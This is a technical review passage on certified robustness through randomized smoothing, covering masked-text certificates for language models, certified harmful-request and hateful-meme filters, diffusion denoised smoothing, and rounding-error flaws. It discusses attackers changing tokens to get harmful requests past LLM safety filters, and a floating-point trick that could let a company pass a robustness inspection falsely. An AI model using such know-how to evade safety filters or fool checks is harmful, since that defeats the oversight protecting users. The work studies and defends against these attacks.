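Gaussian noise makes no sense for words, so defenders of language models usually mask some of the words at random. The certificate gives the number of words an attacker can change without changing the answer. If the masks hide every changed word, the model's input is the same as it would be without the attack. Suppose the attacker changes one word and the defender masks 90% of them. The changed word is visible in only 10% of the masked copies, so the attack can affect at most 10% of the votes, and an answer with more than 60% is safe. If the defender masks only 40%, the attack could affect 60% of the votes, and even a unanimous answer would not be safe. A majority vote can therefore certify something only if the defender masks more than half the words, which leaves the model with very little text as input.

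Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*, had the language model fill in the masked words itself before classifying the text. This needs no training and no access to the model's parameters. They tested it with Alpaca, an open model, on film reviews and news articles. With 5% of words changed, certified accuracy was higher than with masking alone, by 11.5% on the reviews and 26.3% on the news. These are probably relative gains, since elsewhere the paper describes a rise from 57% to 64.5% as 13.2%. When the masking was too heavy for the model to infer the meaning, they deleted the masks instead, so some of the gain may come from deletion. Their certificates are also not quite strict, because they multiply the share of votes that an attack could affect by an estimated factor, where a strict bound would use 1.

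*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) objects that nobody checks whether the model's substitutions fit the context. Bad substitutions lose votes, but they do not invalidate the certificate, for the same reason that a bad image denoiser does not. The paper's alternative has a more serious problem. A language model first removes the less important words, and the certificate counts changes to the shortened text, but an attacker who edits the original could influence which words remain.

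### Safety filters and the voting threshold

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) certified a filter for harmful requests. They gave each token (a word or part of a word) a 10% chance of being replaced with a random one, repaired the text with a diffusion language model, and asked GPT-4o whether the result was harmful. Using a million noisy copies of each of 50 harmful requests, they certified the filter's classification against 2.02 changed tokens on average. By their own annotation, an attacker could change 2.12 tokens on average before the request might stop being harmful, which leaves little room for a stronger certificate.

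The filter flags a request if more than 0.0046% of the copies, or about one in 22,000, look harmful, because a majority vote could not have certified anything with so little noise. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the radii for several detectors with a threshold of 10% or 50%, the average radius fell to zero. The low threshold makes it hard for an attacker to get a harmful request through, but a handful of mistaken votes can also block a harmless one. They chose the threshold using a set of harmless prompts and acknowledge that this does not establish the false-alarm rate in general. A working filter would also have to check tens of thousands of copies of every message, which takes a lot of computation. Certifying all their configurations took about two weeks on eight H800 cards.

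In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) extended the certificate to attacks that change an image and its accompanying text together. They tested LLaVA-Guard, a safety filter for image-text pairs, on memes whose picture and caption are harmless separately but hateful together. With a denoiser on the image side, the average certified image radius was 3.99 when the text was fixed and 3.76 when the attacker could also append one token. These averages cover only the 100 examples that at least one of the compared methods could certify.

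The radii are much larger than those for ImageNet, partly because the filter uses the same 0.0046% threshold instead of a majority vote. With a threshold τ in place of one half, the radius for a vote share p becomes σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)). At σ = 1, a vote share of one half then gives a radius of 3.91, whereas a majority vote would give zero. The certificate guarantees only that a flagged meme stays flagged, so it does not protect against an attacker who wants the filter to block a harmless one. Each example took about 500 seconds on an H100 card.

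## Certifying with an off-the-shelf diffusion model

The denoisers from 2020 had to be trained separately for each noise level, and on ImageNet they still certified far fewer images than classifiers trained with noise did. Carlini and colleagues replaced them with a diffusion model that other researchers had trained to generate images. Denoised smoothing only requires a model that removes Gaussian noise, and a diffusion model learns to do this for noise of any strength.

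To train a diffusion model, one takes an image x, picks a step t from a fixed schedule and mixes the image with noise,

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · z,

where z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The constant α_t is close to 1 at the first step and close to 0 at the last, so the image fades as the noise grows. The model takes in x_t and t and predicts z. Subtracting the predicted noise gives an estimate of the clean image. To generate a new picture, one starts from pure noise, estimates a clean image, mixes a little less noise back in and repeats this hundreds of times. The smoothing defence uses only a single estimate.

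### Matching the noise

Smoothing adds noise to an image at full strength, whereas the diffusion model learned from faded images. Multiplying the noisy image x + σz by √α_t gives it the form the model was trained on, provided that √α_t · σ equals √(1 − α_t). Squaring and rearranging gives

σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t.

For σ = 0.25, the procedure is as follows.

1. Convert σ to the model's pixel scale. The model's pixel values run from −1 to 1, twice the usual range, so σ becomes 0.5.
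2. Find the step t that satisfies the formula. Here 0.25 = (1 − α_t)/α_t, so α_t = 0.8.
3. Add noise at σ = 0.5 and multiply the result by √0.8, or about 0.894.
4. Run the diffusion model once and classify the estimated clean image.
5. Repeat with fresh noise, count the votes and compute the radius as usual. Halve it to return to the 0-to-1 scale.

With a lower bound of 0.9865 on the vote share, the radius is 0.5 × 2.21 ≈ 1.1 on the model's scale, which is 0.55 on the usual scale.

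If the defender misses the factor of two when reporting the radius, the certificate is false. For example, with noise at σ = 0.25 on the model's scale, the defender would claim a radius of 0.55 when the theorem guarantees only 0.28. If the defender instead adds the right amount of noise but looks up the step for σ = 0.25, where α_t is 0.94, the model removes too little noise. This lowers the vote share but leaves the certificate valid.

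### Results

On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with BEiT, a 305-million-parameter classifier that is 88.6% accurate on clean images. They did not change either model. The table compares their certified accuracy with the best earlier result at each radius and with the 2021 results of Kyungmin Lee, who had already tried a diffusion-type denoiser.

| ImageNet | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
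|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model and BEiT | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Noise level used | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Best earlier method | 57.0% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| Lee | 41% | 24% | 11% | – | – |

The abstract reports a 30-point improvement over denoised smoothing, which matches the gap to Lee's 41% at radius 0.5. The gap to the 33% of Salman and colleagues is 38 points. Carlini and colleagues write that they beat all earlier methods up to radius 2, but their table shows them slightly behind at 1.5 and 2.0. Those two gaps are within the sampling error of about three points for 1,000 test images, while the ten-point deficit at radius 3 exceeds it.

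No single system achieves every result in the top row, because each entry uses whichever noise level worked best. A defender who chose σ = 0.5 would certify 67.8% at radius 0.5 and nothing at 2.0.

Carlini and colleagues attribute the weakness at large radii to the diffusion model sometimes replacing details destroyed by heavy noise with features of another class. The sample size probably contributes too, since they used only 10,000 noisy copies per ImageNet photograph. At σ = 1.0, certifying a radius of 3 then requires that no more than three of the 10,000 votes go to other classes. With 100,000 copies, about 100 votes could, which is more than three times the proportion.

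On CIFAR-10, they used both a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection of photographs, and a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 alone. They also fine-tuned each classifier on CIFAR-10 images that they had noised and then denoised.

| CIFAR-10 | Extra data | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, unchanged | Yes | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
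| ViT, fine-tuned | Yes | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
| Best earlier method | Yes | 74.9% | 63.4% | 51.9% | 39.6% |
| Wide-ResNet, unchanged | No | 70.6% | 55.7% | 40.0% | 26.1% |
| Wide-ResNet, fine-tuned | No | 76.7% | 63.8% | 49.5% | 36.4% |
| Best earlier method | No | 71.0% | 60.4% | 52.4% | 39.8% |

Fine-tuning helped the Wide-ResNet about as much as extra data and a different architecture helped the ViT, but neither model beat the earlier methods at radii of 0.75 and 1.0.

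### Many noise levels, one step

A diffusion model that runs once at a fixed noise level does the same job as the 2020 denoisers, but does it better. To find out why, Carlini and colleagues trained seven diffusion models on different ranges of noise and measured the ViT's accuracy on the denoised CIFAR-10 images. At σ = 0.5, a model trained only at that level gave 60.1%. Training at 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 together gave 68.1%, and the standard full range gave 72.3%. So training on additional noise levels improves the denoiser even though it is used at only one. At σ = 1.0, however, a model trained on noise between 0 and 1 did slightly better than the full-range model, with 46.0% against 44.8%.

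Running the model for many steps, as in image generation, produces sharper pictures but tends to make them less faithful to the original, because each step adds fresh noise. The first estimate already uses all the information the noisy image contains about the original, and later steps can only lose some of it. In Carlini and colleagues' examples, one step gives a blurry version of the original, while the full process gives a realistic picture of something else.

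The fresh noise, rather than the number of steps, seems to be the problem. A deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh noise, beat the single step for both classifiers. At σ = 1.0, it raised accuracy on single denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8% for the Wide-ResNet and from 50.8% to 54.0% for the ViT. It also ran the diffusion model 35 times per image, which is a lot of computation when every certificate takes thousands of copies. Carlini and colleagues did not turn these accuracy figures into certificates.

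### What "for free" leaves out

The title of the 2022 paper describes robustness as "for free", which is true of training, because the defender trains nothing and one diffusion model serves every noise level. The method does need a good diffusion model that someone has already trained on the right kind of image. Such a model is more likely to exist for everyday photographs than for, say, a rare type of medical scan.

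Much of the improvement also comes from the classifier. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, ran the method on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110, the design Salman and colleagues had used. Without fine-tuning, its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 45.2%, compared with 41% for the 2020 denoiser and 63.0% for the diffusion model with the ViT. The 2020 denoiser was trained using the classifier's gradients, so the comparison somewhat understates the benefit of the diffusion model. Still, a defender with an old classifier should not expect to match the ViT results.

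Certification is also slow. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 CIFAR-10 images a second on an A100 card. At that speed, 100,000 copies of one image take about two minutes, and certifying the full test set of 10,000 images takes 14 days for each noise level. For ImageNet, they report a latency of 1.5 seconds per image at a batch size of 32. This is probably the time for a whole batch, in which case 10,000 copies of one image take about eight minutes. If it is the time for each copy, they take more than four hours.

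### Improvements since 2022

After one step, the denoised image equals the original plus σ times the error in the predicted noise, so the classifier has to cope with the denoiser's errors. Hedayatnia and colleagues look for bad errors to train the classifier on, rather than the typical ones it would see in ordinary fine-tuning. They draw random noise, denoise the image, and shift the noise a little in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss. Then they denoise again and train the classifier on the result.

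On ImageNet, this method certified 74% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 68% for ordinary fine-tuning and 62% for the unchanged classifier. At radius 3, the figures were 29%, 22% and 13%, so the method may have removed the old weakness at large radii. The ImageNet figures come from only 100 photographs and can be off by up to ten points. The CIFAR-10 results are more reliable because they come from 500 images. With a ResNet-110, the method certified 54.6% at radius 0.75 and 46.6% at radius 1.0, higher than every entry for those radii in the table above.

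*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, by Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), returns to many-step denoising. It starts from pure noise and, at each step, pulls the model's current estimate slightly toward the input image before adding fresh noise. Each pull reveals a little about the input, and therefore about any attack on it. The method tracks the total using differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting how much a random output can reveal about its input. It stops pulling when the total reaches what a single noisy copy of the input, at noise level σ, would reveal, so the usual formula for the radius holds.

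They compared methods by the share of images classified correctly with a certificate of any radius. At σ = 1.0, one-step denoising scored 62.0% and the adaptive method 60.4%. The adaptive method led by 46.8% to 38.4% at σ = 1.5, and by 32.0% to 26.8% at σ = 2.0. It reached these figures by denoising each noisy copy five times and taking a vote. DensePure, an earlier method that also votes over several many-step runs but without the guidance, came within about a point of the adaptive method at both higher noise levels. That is a difference of two or three images in a test of 250, so most of the gain over one-step denoising may come from voting.

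A third approach chooses the noise level separately for each image, since some images tolerate far more noise than others. An attacker could change that choice, so Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) certify it too in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*. One smoothed classifier picks the noise level, a second classifies the image at that level, and the final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. Sun et al. split the failure probability between the two stages and formalized their proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. On CIFAR-10, certification took 22.6 seconds per image, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

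Their headline gains of 15.6% to 20.0% on CIFAR-10 are relative improvements over an earlier method that also varies the noise. At radius 0.5, for example, certified accuracy rose from 39.2% to 45.3%, but a fixed σ = 0.5 with no fine-tuning reached 49.5%. The new method does better at larger radii. At 1.75, it certified 8.8% and the fixed level certified nothing. On ImageNet, the fixed level was likewise slightly ahead up to radius 1.5, but at 2.0 it certified nothing, while the new method certified 17.0%. A defender gains one system that covers a wide range of radii, with some loss of accuracy at the small ones.

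### Are such small radii worth certifying?

A Euclidean distance of 0.5, spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 pixel values of an ImageNet photograph, changes each value by about a third of one brightness step out of 255, which is too little to store in an ordinary image file. An attacker can concentrate the change in fewer pixels, but not by much. Turning a patch of ten by ten pixels from black to white is a distance of 17, far beyond the largest radius in the ImageNet table.

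Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) address this objection in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (ℓp is a family of distance measures that includes Euclidean distance). They acknowledge that the assumed attacker is unrealistic, since real attackers need not keep their changes small but rarely control every pixel. They also concede that companies deploy vulnerable models anyway and seldom use certified defences.

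Their main reply is that a classifier should at least be stable under tiny changes. If a meaningless perturbation changes its answer, the classifier relies on something no person would consider relevant, which is a defect whether or not anyone exploits it. They also argue that nothing better is available to certify. Nobody can formally define "looks the same to a person", and if a second neural network judged similarity, an attacker could fool both networks at once. Work on small distances also carries over to other attacks. For example, one can certify against rotations by bounding the angle instead of the change in pixels.

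The minimum-requirement argument is sound, but it makes the certificate only a test that a safe system should pass, which is much less than protection. Mangal and colleagues motivate robustness with physical attacks, such as eyeglass frames that fool face recognition and patches that make a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit. These changes are visible, and a certificate at radius 0.5 would almost certainly not cover them.

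Mangal and colleagues also hold that certification is useful mainly when the model's training was designed for it, which would count against off-the-shelf components. Accuracy results on ImageNet are evidence against this view. At radius 1, diffusion denoised smoothing certified more than twice as large a share of images as LipNeXt, a network that two of these researchers helped build for certification. Their argument is stronger on speed, because a deployed system might reject any input it cannot certify, and it could hardly spend minutes on each one.

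### Rounding errors

The theorem behind smoothing assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for adversarial examples just inside certified radii, which rounding errors might have made slightly too large. They found such examples for linear classifiers and for neural networks certified by deterministic methods, and reported finding them under randomized smoothing for up to 21% of certified MNIST images.

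The smoothing result is doubtful. Voráček and Hein (2022) could not reproduce it in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* and suggested two reasons. Jin and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the vote in a finite sample changed, which can happen by chance when the vote is close. They also tried 1,000 candidates per image, which made a chance success more likely. Jin and colleagues' own figures support this explanation. At the heaviest noise, the success rate fell from 21.1% with 100 noisy copies to 4.8% with 10,000, whereas the effect of a rounding error should not disappear with more copies. At σ = 1.0 with 10,000 copies, the attack succeeded on one image out of 2,115. Jin and colleagues list the interaction with the failure probability among the questions they left open.

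Voráček and Hein found a real flaw and built a classifier that exploits it. The classifier takes a single pixel value x, subtracts 210/255, adds it back and checks whether the result is exactly x. In exact arithmetic, the check would always succeed. On a computer, it succeeds for practically every noisy copy of a pixel whose true value is 210/255, because adding the noise has already rounded the number in a compatible way. It succeeds for only 46% of noisy copies of a black pixel. With 100,000 noisy copies at σ = 0.5, smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, although the black pixel, which gets the opposite answer, is only 0.82 away.

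The theorem fails here because its proof relies on overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby images, and after rounding they may hardly overlap. Voráček and Hein estimate that for a typical CIFAR-10 image there is another, differing by at most two brightness steps per value, that could have produced only about 2 in 10 million of the first image's noisy copies. They used this to build a two-class classifier with a certified radius of 3 on each of 1,000 test images, even though every one of those images has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a dishonest company could hide such a component in an ordinary network to pass a robustness inspection on a leaked test set, much as carmakers cheated on diesel emissions.

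Jin and colleagues propose interval arithmetic, which tracks the range of possible rounding errors, and demonstrate it on linear classifiers. Applying it only to the radius formula would not stop the pixel trick, because that trick corrupts the votes. Voráček and Hein round every noisy pixel to a whole brightness step before it enters the network. This leaves a limited number of possible values, so they compute the probability of each to high precision and draw the noisy pixels directly, using random integers. The rounding counts as part of the base classifier, so the theorem applies again, and it would still apply if a diffusion model came after the rounding.

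Reusing the same noise for all images increased the time to certify a CIFAR-10 image from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds. Results barely changed for the ordinary networks tested. For example, at σ = 0.25 and radius 0.5, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 60.0% with the remedy and 60.2% without it. For the pixel trick, the certified radius shrank from 1.26 to 0.6, so it no longer reaches the black pixel.
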